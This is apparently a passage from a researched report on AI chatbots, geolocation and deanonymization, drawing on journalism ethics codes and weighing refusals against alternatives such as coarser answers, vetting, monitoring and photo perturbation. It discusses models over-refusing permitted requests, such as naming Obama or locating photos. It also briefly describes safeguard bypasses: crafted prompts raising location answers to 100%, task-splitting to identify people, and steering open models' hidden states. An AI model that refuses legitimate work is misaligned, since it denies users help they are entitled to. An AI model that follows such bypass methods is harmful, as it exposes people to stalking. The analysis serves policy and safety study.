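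OpenAI (2025) says it leaves sites that mainly collect personal information out of its training data and masks many of the personal details that remain. This makes a model less likely to reproduce an address from that data, but it makes less difference once the model can search the web and open a data broker's page.

Data brokers are little help in identifying the person behind a photograph or pseudonym, so a chatbot's refusal could protect people. But the refusal also hinders honest users more, because they have fewer other ways to find the answer. When an answer is easy to find elsewhere, a refusal does little good because a stalker can find it there too.

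Refusal works best when honest users have another route that is closed to harmful ones. The woman with a protective order can ask a court to help get it served, and a judge will look at her evidence. Her husband would have to convince the judge too. Similarly, a reporter who can't get the mayor's personal phone number from a chatbot can call her office for comment. If a model refuses to work out where a photograph was taken, a trained investigator can use her own skills, but a family searching for a missing son has neither that training nor a court to turn to.

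### Refusing too much

Models sometimes refuse requests that are unlikely to hurt anybody. In the tests described earlier, two models would not name Barack Obama in a photograph, o4-mini often refused to work out where pictures were taken, and HopeChat refused questions about stalking that did not mention domestic violence. Anthropic also tells customers that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself mean they have broken the rules, in effect accepting that the blocks stop some permitted work.

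OpenAI's examples offer a small test of both kinds of mistake. The five requests concern the mayor's office number, her mobile number, the estate agents, the Acme staff and the alumni directory. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on Futurism's test, but it would get four of these five wrong, all but the mobile number. A model that supplied whatever the user asked for would get two wrong, the mobile number and the Acme list.

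That does not make the second model better. A user denied an office number can find it on the city's website in a minute, while handing over hundreds of people's home addresses and Social Security numbers could do lasting damage. A useful benchmark would need many more pairs like the mayor's two numbers. It would also have to report wrongful refusals and wrongful disclosures separately, so that a developer could not use a good score on one to hide a bad score on the other.

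The Acme example also poses a problem for reporters. In OpenAI's example of a bad answer, the model collects names from professional networking sites and works out likely email addresses. Reporters investigating a company commonly start the same way. They list its current and former employees and work out how to reach them, then write to as many as they can, because employees often know about wrongdoing long before anyone else does.

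OpenAI's example is extreme because the user also wants home addresses and credit card details. The model might well help a reporter who asks only for names and work emails. But if it refuses, telling it about the investigation should not help her, because the rule has no exception for journalism. She can still build the list by hand and then upload it for the model to sort. A large newspaper can assign a researcher to do this, but in a two-person newsroom it may take up the week the reporter had set aside for interviews.

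OpenAI has been trying to make ChatGPT less obstructive in general. Its release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, made in response to users' feedback, that "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and similar interruptions. The update was not specifically about privacy. A reporter who had been unable to get an official's office number would probably welcome it, but users' feedback is a poor guide to how far such changes should go. Users can complain about needless refusals, but a person whose address a chatbot gives to someone else is not the user and may never find out about the request.

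## How journalists decide whom to identify and what to publish

The subject of a news story, like someone whose address a chatbot gives away, often did not ask for the attention and may not know that anyone is looking into her. Journalists and human rights investigators have written codes to protect such people while letting the investigation continue. AI developers could borrow from these codes, although their writers expected a person to apply them.

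### The tests in the codes

Journalists applying the public-interest test decide whether the public's need to know outweighs the harm of identifying or exposing someone. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, whose code also binds the BBC, has one of the more exact versions. Under its *Section eight* (2021), a broadcaster that infringes someone's privacy must be able to demonstrate why this was "warranted" in the particular case. Ofcom's examples of public interest are revealing crime, protecting public health or safety, exposing misleading claims and disclosing incompetence that affects the public.

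CheckFirst's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), known as the ObSINT guidelines, come from a small group of practitioners. The guidelines distinguish the public interest from what the public is curious about. They recommend that a team write down an investigation's public purpose at the start and revisit it as the work goes on. This might help a team tracing a militia commander notice that it has strayed from its purpose, for example by reading his daughter's posts.

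The test also depends on who the person is. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) gives private individuals more say over what journalists reveal about them than it gives public figures and others who seek "power, influence or attention". The code also distinguishes legal access to information from an ethical justification for publishing it, so the fact that information is already public is not enough to justify publishing it. Ofcom says children under sixteen do not lose their privacy just because their parents are famous.

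Under the principle OHCHR calls data minimisation, an investigator should collect something only if she can state a purpose for it, it is necessary for that purpose, and the collection is proportionate. Suppose she wants to show that a commander was at a prison on a certain day. She could collect a photograph of him at the gate, but not pictures of his wife's birthday party, because she doesn't need them. Downloading ten years of posts by all his relatives might turn up one more useful photograph, but it would be disproportionate.

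OHCHR prefers collecting items one by one to automated bulk collection, partly because investigators who download everything may not know what they hold. It also warns against collecting too little, since posts disappear. Gisela Pérez de Acha, in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, would drop data minimisation for reporters. She argues that prosecutors have to respect a suspect's legal rights, while journalists answer to the public and need only ask whether material is relevant to the story. The argument has some force, because reporters often can't tell what will matter until they have it. But if someone steals a reporter's files, the people in them are as exposed as they would be if a prosecutor had lost the files.

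CheckFirst recommends corroborating findings with several sources, asking colleagues to review them and stating a level of confidence for each. In 2017 Bellingcat located an execution site where satellite images showed what looked like bloodstains. Pérez de Acha would want a witness, or someone who had analysed the stains, before treating them as blood.

Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* promise people accused of wrongdoing a reasonable time to reply, with exceptions for people who are hard to reach, such as spies and drug lords. A reply can correct a mistake, though journalists can't treat silence as confirmation. The Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* describes how The Insider, a Russian outlet, used a leaked database to report that a senior official's daughter held French citizenship. She had not answered its questions, and the French government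 had declined to confirm the claim. After publication, she showed another outlet a French residence permit, which suggested she might only have a home there, and The Insider had to amend its story.

The last test comes just before publication, when an editor removes details that readers do not need. Ofcom tells broadcasters not to reveal the location of a person's home or family without permission unless doing so is warranted. Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) give the less obvious example of a human rights activist who films a video from her own home. An investigator who publishes the exact location may lead the authorities to her. The researcher with the video of the roadside shooting could face the same problem, and might publish where the prisoners died but withhold the camera's position.

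Removing details conflicts with another norm, showing readers how the investigator reached her conclusion, because anyone can repeat the published steps and recover what the editor took out. Bellingcat's Aric Toler told Big Think that there was no good solution, because "you can't control what the mob does". AI models make this problem worse, since a reader who couldn't have located a photograph himself can now ask a chatbot to do it.

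### Naming an immigration prosecutor

In February 2025 the magazine Texas Observer named the man it believed ran a racist X account with more than 17,000 followers. The account's owner had called himself a fascist and written that America was a white nation. According to the magazine's article, *ICE Prosecutor in Dallas Runs White Supremacist X Account*, the man was a lawyer who represented ICE in deportation hearings.

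The public-interest case for identifying him is strong, because he used the government's power over the kind of people he had insulted. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats pointed out that ICE's code of conduct forbids behaviour "on or off duty" that could make the public question an employee's judgment or trustworthiness. That counts against the defence that what he wrote off duty was his own affair.

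The Observer matched the account to the lawyer through his past employers, his universities, a lawsuit over a vaccine mandate and an uncommon picture of a flag. At one court hearing, its reporters also saw him drafting a post at 1:14 p.m., under a profile picture resembling the account's, and the account posted at 1:15.

The timing alone proves little. At a hypothetical 50 posts in a 16-hour day, the account would have about a one in 20 chance of posting in any given minute. The profile picture makes the observation much stronger. The observation also came from outside the account, which mattered because the owner had warned that some personal details in his posts might be "misdirection". A reporter could use that warning to dismiss every detail that did not fit, and then no evidence could prove her wrong.

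The magazine asked two analysts at an outside research company to review the identification, and they judged the evidence strong. It also emailed its findings to the lawyer, phoned him and approached him outside the courtroom, where he told the reporter to call his press office.

The Observer did worse at removing details. The article gave the town where he lived and described his wife's appearance, work and dog, because posts on the account matched them. Bellingcat's standards call for care not to expose relatives unnecessarily, and his wife held no office. The paper could have told readers that details about his wife also matched, and shown those details only to the outside analysts.

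The magazine could also have taken its evidence privately to ICE or to the bar that licensed him, but it is doubtful that this would have worked, since ICE would not even confirm to the Observer that it employed him. The Daily Beast's *ICE Prosecutor Unmasked as Racist Troll Is Back at Work* reports that he disappeared from court schedules after the article but returned the following year. An opponent of naming him could therefore say that his family lost its privacy for very little benefit, though a supporter could answer that the people he faces in court, and their lawyers, now know who he is.

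### Naming Banksy

Reuters' *In search of Banksy* (2026) named the pseudonymous British street artist over his lawyer's objections. Banksy holds no public office, but he mocks governments in his murals, and his pictures sell for millions.

Reuters argued that people who try to shape political debate should expect scrutiny and sometimes unmasking, and that Banksy's profitable anonymity had let him avoid that scrutiny. It also asked whether the authorities treat him more gently than other graffiti artists. In September 2025 he painted a judge beating a protester on the wall of the Royal Courts of Justice in London. By December the government had spent £23,690 removing the mural, and the justice ministry would not say whether he had paid anything towards it.

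Banksy's lawyer replied that anonymity lets artists criticise the powerful without fear of retaliation. He said Banksy had faced "fixated, threatening and extremist behaviour" for years, but declined to describe the threats. Reuters answered that Britain's legal and political establishment seems comfortable with Banksy's work. That reply addresses the risk of censorship but not the risk of an obsessive stranger, the usual danger when someone loses a pseudonym.

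The codes are less clear about Banksy than about the prosecutor. He plainly seeks influence and attention, so under the Society of Professional Journalists' code his claim to privacy is weaker than a private person's. Of Ofcom's examples, only revealing crime comes close to fitting, and graffiti is a minor crime. The necessity test also counts against Reuters, which could have reported the cost of the mural and the apparent leniency without naming anyone. Reuters wrote that the public had a "deep interest" in his identity, a phrase that blurs the distinction CheckFirst draws.

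Reuters' principle is also very broad. It would cover an anonymous critic of a dictatorship, since she is trying to shape political debate too. Reuters' other reasons, the profit and the low risk of retaliation, would exclude her, so its argument depends heavily on them.

According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the artist's apparent name had long been easy to find online, and a British newspaper had published evidence for it in 2008. This weakens the arguments both for and against publishing the name again, because doing so gives less to readers who wanted to know it and does the artist less harm. Reuters added certainty, which removed whatever protection doubt still gave him.

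The Baron's *Reuters unmasks Banksy for better or worse* (2026) reports that Reuters withheld some personal details out of respect for Banksy's privacy. It also quotes a reporter at *The Sun*, a British tabloid, who asked why the press should drag him into the limelight when he had never sought it.

The investigation also shows why corroboration matters. For a time, the evidence pointed to a well-known musician. He had entered Ukraine shortly before Banksy's murals appeared there, and a source had met him at a hotel in Kyiv. A woman who had seen the painters without their masks said she did not recognise his photograph, but her eyes widened when she saw it. Banksy's former manager had named him in a television interview, then added that he might be joking.

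None of this showed that the musician was Banksy. Reuters then worked out which New York building appeared in photographs in the manager's book, and dated a billboard on its roof to September 2000. This led to police records of an arrest, which included a handwritten confession by a man other than the musician. Reuters had found the name by locating and dating a photograph, two tasks a chatbot might help with.

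### The Boston Marathon

On 15 April 2013, two bombs killed three people near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Reddit users opened a forum to find the bombers. They collected photographs of the crowd, marked people with rucksacks and compared the bags with pictures of the debris, much as professional investigators do.

Photographs of two young spectators, one of them a teenager, spread online. The *New York Post* put the pair on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", though neither had anything to do with the attack.

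On 18 April the FBI released pictures of two suspects, and some Reddit users thought that one resembled a university student who had been missing since March. That night a rumour spread that the police had named the student over their radio, and several journalists repeated it. By morning it was clear that the suspects were two brothers. The student's family, who had been asking the public to help find him, had received a stream of abuse. Reddit's general manager apologised to them on 22 April, and people found the student's body in a river the next day.

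The crowd's only evidence was a resemblance and a rumour. The student probably came to mind because his family had shared his photograph widely, which had no bearing on his guilt. The claim looked better supported as more people repeated it, but they were all relying on the same few posts. He could not reply, and nobody on the forum tried to rule him out before naming him.

Reddit already prohibited users from posting personal information, but nobody had the job of reading each accusation before it appeared. The *Post* had editors and still published its front page about the two spectators. The spectators could sue the newspaper, which later settled with them, whereas the student's family faced a crowd of people using pseudonyms. The rumour about the masked officer in Minneapolis followed a similar course in 2026, this time with a face generated by a chatbot.

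### What investigators do in practice

Most of the evidence on whether investigators follow their codes comes from interviews and individual cases. These can show where the codes are hard to follow, but not how often investigators break them.

Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes a researcher who compiled a list of Russian soldiers during the invasion of Ukraine and still wonders whether this was ethical. Many of the men probably had little choice about fighting, and some may since have died. A list like hers could help connect a unit to a crime, but it also names many people whom nobody has accused of one. OHCHR wants investigators to settle such questions before they collect anything.

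The codes are particularly unclear about stolen data. A member of Bellingcat wrote in UnHerd that the group generally relies on public material, but faced a "quandary" over the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Personal records sold on Russia's black market could help to identify the poisoners. Bellingcat's standards forbid researchers to steal information or pay witnesses for statements, but leave open whether they may use records that someone else has stolen. The public interest in naming people who carried out a nerve-agent attack is very strong, but investigators who buy such records help fund a market that stalkers can also use.

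Professions also differ on whether investigators may disguise who they are online. According to *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes*, employers often forbid journalists to do so, while human rights researchers may use invented profiles to protect themselves. CheckFirst accepts invented profiles for safety but says that investigators should not base their data collection on deception. In practice, it is hard to separate these two uses.

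### Newsroom rules on AI

Newsroom AI policies deal more with writing than with finding people. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* gives its own journalists approved AI tools but forbids freelancers to use AI to draft, edit or rephrase their copy. The Associated Press revised its rules in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may use AI for early research, translation and summaries, but not as a substitute for checking sources or for editorial judgment. Under these rules, a reporter could presumably ask a chatbot where a photograph was taken, but would have to confirm the answer before publishing it.

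Bellingcat's policy explicitly allows researchers to use generative AI to help work out where a picture was taken, if a human employee fully verifies the result. Researchers must also tell editors at the earliest stage, tell readers, and protect sensitive data. The last condition could rule out many uploads, because a video sent to a chatbot goes to the company that runs it.

Bellingcat has no separate AI rule for identifying people, and none appears in the published accounts of the other two policies. This is a gap because misidentifying a person usually does more harm than misidentifying a place.

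CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* cites a survey from late 2024 in which about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy, though the figure has almost certainly changed since. Editors and experts told Columbia Journalism Review in 2026 that a written policy also needs training and oversight. In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief because it contained a quotation that AI had made up.

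### Which tests a chatbot could apply

An editor knows the reporter, reads the draft and can hold the story for another week. A chatbot usually has only the conversation.

| Test | An editor can | A chatbot can |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Question the reporter and read the story | Consider a stated purpose, which the user may have invented |
| Role of the person sought | Confirm it | Recognise prominent officials and guess about others |
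| Necessity | Cut what the story does not need | Give no more detail than the task requires |
| Corroboration | Insist on another source | List the evidence for and against, and suggest checks |
| Chance to reply | Delay publication | Remind the user to ask |
| Little data | Have files deleted | Leave out personal details it comes across |
| Removing details | Check the final version | Edit a draft, if the user shares one |
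| Accountability | Publish a correction and answer to a court | Correct itself, if the user returns |

Testing whether a detail is necessary is useful for agents, because an agent that finds a home address while preparing a briefing can leave it out without guessing what the user intends. The test is less helpful with photographs. A tourist may need only the name of the bay, while the researcher needs the exact stretch of road, so a rule that favoured vague answers would hinder the person with the better reason for asking. A chatbot could also consider what is at the location now. Revealing the road where prisoners died months ago is less dangerous than revealing a balcony where a woman may be staying this week.

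One of Bellingcat's questions is what would happen if the information were wrong, and a chatbot can apply it almost unchanged. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a bombing suspect and asks which missing student he resembles. Any name the chatbot gave would be an accusation based only on looks. No matter who is asking, the chatbot can decline to suggest private individuals and explain how to contact the police.

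Chatbots are less reliable at checking evidence. CJR reported that in the Tow Center's 2025 test, each of the seven chatbots called at least one genuine press photograph AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because it had not found the picture in the press. An investigator who trusted that answer could discard real evidence of an attack. Newer models may do better, but OHCHR still expects either the user or the developer of an automated tool to be able to explain in court how it works. A chatbot's guess about a location would be hard to defend there unless the researcher had matched the features in the image to the place herself.

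Journalists' codes of ethics depend heavily on editing before publication. An investigator may learn a soldier's full name, his address and his children's school, but publish only that he commanded a checkpoint, because her editor cuts the rest to protect his family. A chatbot that helps with the research cannot verify that anyone will make those cuts. If it applies the rules for publication to her questions, it withholds facts that her editor would have let her gather, but the looser rules for research would let it give the same facts to a doxxer, who has no editor to cut them.

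The model also cannot make anyone answerable for the result. Someone wrongly named by a newspaper can read the article, demand a correction and sue, but someone wrongly named by a chatbot in a private conversation may not find out until a stranger arrives at her door. The company would need some way to check that the user has an editor before the model could rely on an editor's judgment.

### Freelancers, activists and victims

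Codes written by professionals tend to suit people who have colleagues and lawyers. CheckFirst intends its guidelines for individuals as well as organisations, but its examples of good practice include a data-protection assessment, a security policy, peer review and a privacy review before publication. An activist filming in a city under siege is unlikely to have any of these. A chatbot that treated such procedures as signs of good faith would help large newsrooms but refuse to help her.

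However, people who aren't professional journalists can follow much of the codes. Anyone with time can look for a second source, and leaving out an address doesn't even take time. In the preamble to its code, the Society of Professional Journalists encourages its use by "all people in all media" and describes it as a guide rather than a set of rules. The Texas Observer worked with an independent researcher and found outside reviewers, while the *New York Post*, with a far larger staff, put two innocent spectators on its front page. A chatbot could therefore consider how a user works rather than who employs her, although a patient liar could imitate careful work.

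The codes are least suited to victims. A woman who needs her violent husband's address so that a court officer can serve him with a protective order has no story to publish, and her private reason would not count under a strict public-interest test. Asking him for a reply could put her in danger, and Bellingcat's exceptions cover people who are hard to reach but not those who are unsafe to contact.

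The Engine Room's *Responsible OSI Workbook* (2022), written for human rights investigators, suits her better because it puts marginalised people first and calls for investigators to address imbalances of power. An investigator who followed it would want to know whether she has reason to fear her husband or he has reason to fear her. A caseworker could look at the court order and talk to her neighbours, but a chatbot would have only the account of whichever of them asked first.

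## Measures other than refusal

A chatbot that can't tell which of two former partners to believe still has options between refusing and answering in full. The easiest is to give less detail.

### Coarser locations

A model could name only the country or city, even when it could identify a more precise location. The man with the holiday photograph would then learn which island the harbour is on. That would help him a great deal if he had no idea where his former partner had gone, but not at all if he already knew the island. The researcher with the war crimes video would usually learn nothing new.

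A more flexible approach is to match the amount of location detail to the picture. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes before it writes a word. These numbers indicate how much location detail suits the scene, even when the model's answer gives too much or too little. The levels of detail lie in order along a single direction in these hidden states.

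The system uses this in two steps. A router picks a level based on the hidden states, and a second component adjusts the hidden states while the model writes to push the answer towards that level. On four models, this brought the answers closer to the appropriate level and changed scores on general tests only modestly. The method also worked on a second set of pictures whose privacy risks were categorised differently.

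A model can match the detail of its answer to the scene, but the scene is a poor guide in the two running examples. The balcony photograph has nobody in it and looks like any tourist's view, while the video shows armed men and their victims, so a cautious router might well treat the video as more sensitive. The photograph also looks the same whoever uploads it. If the woman wanted to check what her own photograph reveals, she would get the same vague answer as her former partner, and might conclude that the photograph was safe to post.

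Users may also be able to prompt a model to give a more precise location than its instructions allow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that specially written prompts could raise commercial models' response rate to location questions to 100%, despite the models' safeguards. An instruction to name only the city is probably no harder to bypass than an instruction to refuse.

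### Checking a place the user proposes

A model could also decline to find a location but agree to check one. If the researcher had narrowed her search to three stretches of road, she could upload a satellite image of each and ask which fits the hill, the water tower and the bend. The model would not help a user who had done none of the searching.

Telling the man that a guess is wrong also gives him information. If he had a list of 64 seafront hotels and the model checked one at a time, he would need about 32 questions on average. If the model also checked whole areas of the island, he could halve the list with each question and would need only six. A developer could make the model refuse to check whole areas and cap the number of guesses for each picture. That would stop someone who had no idea where to start, but a determined man who knows the coast would still get a few useful answers.

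Little evidence exists on how well models do this. The tests described earlier mostly gave a model a picture and asked for a place, so they don't measure how often it would approve a wrong place that the user suggested. Bellingcat's 2023 trial is a warning, because Bing had the city's name in advance and made up a street sign to support its answer. A model that agrees too easily could harm the researcher more than a refusal would, because she would count its agreement as a second opinion.

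### Private people and public events

The model could instead answer freely about events and officials but be more careful about private people. It would help find the road and name the general in a photo of a mass grave, but it would not identify the hotel in a private person's balcony photo. An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on the user's stated purpose.

If a photograph has no people in it, the model would have to apply the rule by considering what kind of place it shows. A road or a checkpoint is public, while a bedroom or a hotel balcony suggests that someone is staying there. But people searching for trafficked children often need to identify the exact hotel from a picture of a room. The rule also does not help a woman who needs her violent husband's address, since he is as private as she is. It is also unclear how the rule applies to an ordinary soldier, who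 is taking part in a public event but has a family at home.

I would expect this default to misfire less often than a fixed limit on detail.

 

### Reserving tools for vetted users

GeoSpy, a program from the Boston company Graylark Technologies, uses details such as plants, architecture and the distance between buildings to estimate where a photograph was taken. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reports that members of the public used it for months, and that some asked for help stalking specific women. The founder pushed back aggressively against these requests. GeoSpy closed to the public in January 2025, after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

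SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?* adds that the requests came from members of the company's own Discord group chat, and that GeoSpy then began marketing itself as "only for law enforcement and government". The founder knew about these users because they had announced what they wanted. The man with the holiday photograph would have kept quiet, so only closing the tool to the public would have stopped him, and that would also have shut out the researcher.

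Reports differ on how precisely GeoSpy, the tool Graylark closed to the public, could locate a photo. heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* describes a tool that could find the city or area but not the street. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*, police can use it to find the specific address, in some cases from an indoor photo with no window. Either way, the closure protected people only briefly, because ordinary chatbots could do much the same by that April.

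The main objection to vetting is that it favours the police and large newsrooms. An official in the Los Angeles police's robbery and homicide division asked for a GeoSpy licence in October 2024, and murder detectives have as good a reason as anyone to find out where a photograph was taken. But GeoSpy's founder also shared a video about using the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. If only government agencies can buy such a tool, the people who investigate those agencies cannot use it.

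A badge also proves where someone works, but not why he wants a location. In 2016 the Associated Press found that police officers across the United States had misused confidential databases to look up romantic partners, neighbours and journalists. The man with the photograph could be a police officer. Requiring a case number for every search and having someone outside the unit review the log would guard against such misuse better than checking his employer.

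Large newsrooms have lawyers and can show a provider a company email address, while a freelancer may have neither. A provider could let press unions or human rights groups vouch for people, or approve a particular investigation instead of an institution. Both options take staff time, and an activist in a besieged city may not be able to wait for approval while platforms delete footage.

Vetting could work fairly well for the woman with the protective order. A victims' advocate with access could read the order, ask questions and run the search for her. Her husband would have to persuade the same advocate to run a search for him. This requires enough advocates, and there are too few, at least for technology abuse.

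### Identity checks

Providers can also check users' identities without restricting the tool to a profession. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that, under a policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can ask some users for a selfie and a passport, driving licence or similar document. Software makes a template of the face from the selfie and compares it with the document. The company said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and offered them a way to appeal.

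Anthropic would learn the man's name from an identity check, but not his purpose. The check might still deter him, as having to face a clerk at a courthouse might. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because another passport is harder to get than another email address. No published figures show how much either effect reduces misuse.

Identity checks burden honest users whom the software flags by mistake. A survivor in hiding or a reporter in exile may have better reasons than most people to keep a passport scan and a face template out of a company's files. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for the checks. The Next Web mentions an earlier security incident in which people found about 2,500 accessible Persona files on a US government-authorised system, though it is unclear how sensitive the files were. A user can avoid the check by giving up the account, which is easier for a stalker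 with one photograph than for a researcher with months of work stored there.

### Monitoring and reports to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users. Software scans activity and flags possible violations of the company's rules. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

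Such a report can alert police to a threat, as it did in the case of a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) cites a police affidavit that traces his messages back to March. He wrote about waiting by her car after volleyball practice to shoot her. In May OpenAI contacted the FBI, which told the police in Palm Beach County. The police identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup.

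Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, adds that detectives compared the chats with the texts she had kept and found details unique to him. His probation includes two years with a GPS ankle monitor and bans him from having weapons or contacting her. The report therefore helped the police unmask an anonymous harasser, which they did with evidence that no chatbot user would have had.

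He had also described his plans in plain words for about two months before the police heard of them, whereas the man with the holiday photograph does not need to describe his.

OpenAI has missed more serious cases. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told a Canadian minister in a letter that OpenAI had banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 but had not referred her because it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it then required. It discovered her second account only after her name became public. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, partly because users might not mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today.

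The San Francisco woman alleges in her lawsuit that OpenAI's software flagged her former boyfriend and deactivated his account in August 2025. She says a human reviewer restored it the next day, even though his chats named people he was stalking.

Lower thresholds for flagging users catch more attackers but also more innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a service's ten million users are planning to attack someone. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users produces about 10,000 false alarms. If reviewers keep all 90 real cases and dismiss 99% of the false alarms, they still report about 100 innocent people to the police, more than half of everyone reported. Those people might include novelists and frightened women writing about what a violent man could do.

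The real proportions are unknown. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of 2026 and 146 government requests for the content of users' data. It doesn't list how many users OpenAI itself reported to the police over threats, and a spokesperson declined to give Waldvogel and De Vynck that number. Without it and some account of what the police found, nobody outside the company can judge whether the threshold is right.

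Monitoring also makes the researcher's work less confidential. Footage of an execution could easily trigger a violence filter, and an OpenAI employee might then read her notes about witnesses. Governments can also request those notes. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety (OpenAI, 2026). That should exclude many requests from a regime she is investigating, but she has to trust the company to recognise them.

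Monitoring is likely to catch groups that make several odd requests at once. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports on a small set of accounts, probably from China, whose users asked OpenAI's models for information about people in the United States, the locations of federal buildings, and advice on face-swapping software. OpenAI banned accounts linked to this and other schemes.

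Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could catch deanonymization in this way, since each step looks like ordinary work. Tianshi Li had already got past models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks when she identified scientists in Anthropic's interviews. A provider might notice someone summarising 89,000 forum profiles, but a market researcher might do that too. A search for one person would involve too little activity to stand out by volume.

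### Altering a photograph before posting it

The woman could protect her photograph herself before anyone asks a chatbot about it. Wang and colleagues built a tool that changes a picture in ways a person can hardly see. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. At some of these steps, the tool slightly alters the picture so that GeoCLIP, a model trained to match images with coordinates, matches it less closely with its true location. Other parts of the method preserve edges and shapes. The researchers hope that features which mislead GeoCLIP will also mislead other models.

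The changes did mislead five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fewer than 5% of the models' guesses fell within a kilometre of the right place. At a 5% success rate, the man would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one close answer from four photographs from the same hotel, if each photograph is treated as independent. At the rate Claude Mythos Preview achieved on ordinary photographs, he would have about a 67% chance. This comparison is rough because the models and pictures differ, and the same changes may not work on models released since then.

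Wang and colleagues found it harder to hide the region or country, since this often means replacing things people can see, such as a distinctive roof. An optional version of the tool makes such replacements, and it cut the models' accuracy to 0% for regions and 20% for countries.

A person who knows the coast can recognise it despite any of these measures. The invisible changes leave the harbour visible, so the man can still compare it with other photographs by eye. They also don't protect pictures she has already posted or pictures her friends post.

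A cruder defence is to write a notice on the picture forbidding geolocation. Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against their agent and found this one highly effective, because both the agent and ordinary models declined to guess. The other three worked less well against the agent than against ordinary models. But a notice works only on models that obey it, and a person can crop it out in seconds.

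Both defences could also hinder investigators. A militia could print the same notice on its execution videos. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could alter pictures for users who consent, but if many people consented by default, altered footage would reach investigators too. If a tool had redrawn the ridge in the Cameroon video to hide the region, the BBC might have looked in the wrong mountains, and the government, which had already called the video fake, would have had some grounds for saying so.

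### Limits on bulk collection

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms slow automated access to users' posts, detect scraping and restrict bulk downloads. At a limit of 1,000 profiles a day, collecting the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their test would take nearly three months. Such a limit would hamper someone trying to unmask every critic of a politician, but it would not affect a man who wants to read one woman's posts, or agents that rely on ordinary web search.

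These limits also hinder journalists and academics. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many of them used to track how posts spread. Neither company did so mainly to prevent deanonymization, but the effect on research was the same. The researcher may have only days to save hundreds of clips from a city under attack, and that activity looks like scraping to a platform's software. An exemption for approved researchers would help her if she qualified, but it would raise the same problems of vetting.

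### Laws on brokers, doxxing and faces

California's Delete Act of 2023 makes it easier for residents to have data brokers delete their personal information, including addresses. They previously had to write to each broker separately. Since January 2026 they have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, and since August the brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them.

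The law does not cover information from public records, including many property records. A woman who rents her new home may gain more than one who buys, because a buyer's name and address go into those records. Her violent husband can also use the deletion system, which may make it harder for a court officer to serve him with court papers. The system has no effect on a photograph of a balcony. Brokers have had to comply for only a few months, too short a time to judge how many addresses have actually been deleted.

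Anti-doxxing laws punish people after the fact, and they vary in how they treat journalists. In the Netherlands, it has been a crime since January 2024 to obtain or spread someone's personal data in order to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder them in their work. The law covers even someone who finds an address with that intent and tells nobody. Journalists are safe as long as intimidation is not their purpose. But a soldier or an immigration officer could argue that the people who identified him meant to hinder his work, and a small newsroom might not be able to afford a legal defence.

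New Jersey relies less on intent. Under Daniel's Law, passed after a gunman murdered a federal judge's son at the family's home in 2020, judges, prosecutors and police officers can demand that others stop publishing their home addresses. The editor of a local news site had lawfully obtained the address of New Brunswick's police director and wanted to report that the director lived about two hours from the city. In June 2025 the state's supreme court ruled against the editor, leaving him free to name the town but not to publish the street address. The law does not cover most of the private people whom stalkers look for.

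Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. This would protect a woman on a train from being identified by a stranger. It should still allow a researcher to compare a face with photographs of one unit's soldiers, because that search is targeted. Data-protection law also restricts the use of biometric data, but makes some allowance for journalism.

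Enforcement is the weak point. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, €30.5 million under older rules. Clearview replied that it has no customers or office in the EU and that the rules don't apply to it.

### Models anyone can download

Coarser answers, vetting, identity checks and monitoring all depend on a company that runs the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it himself can leave them out. Because he also has access to the model's hidden states, he could in principle even push answers towards more detail, using the direction that Chen and colleagues found.

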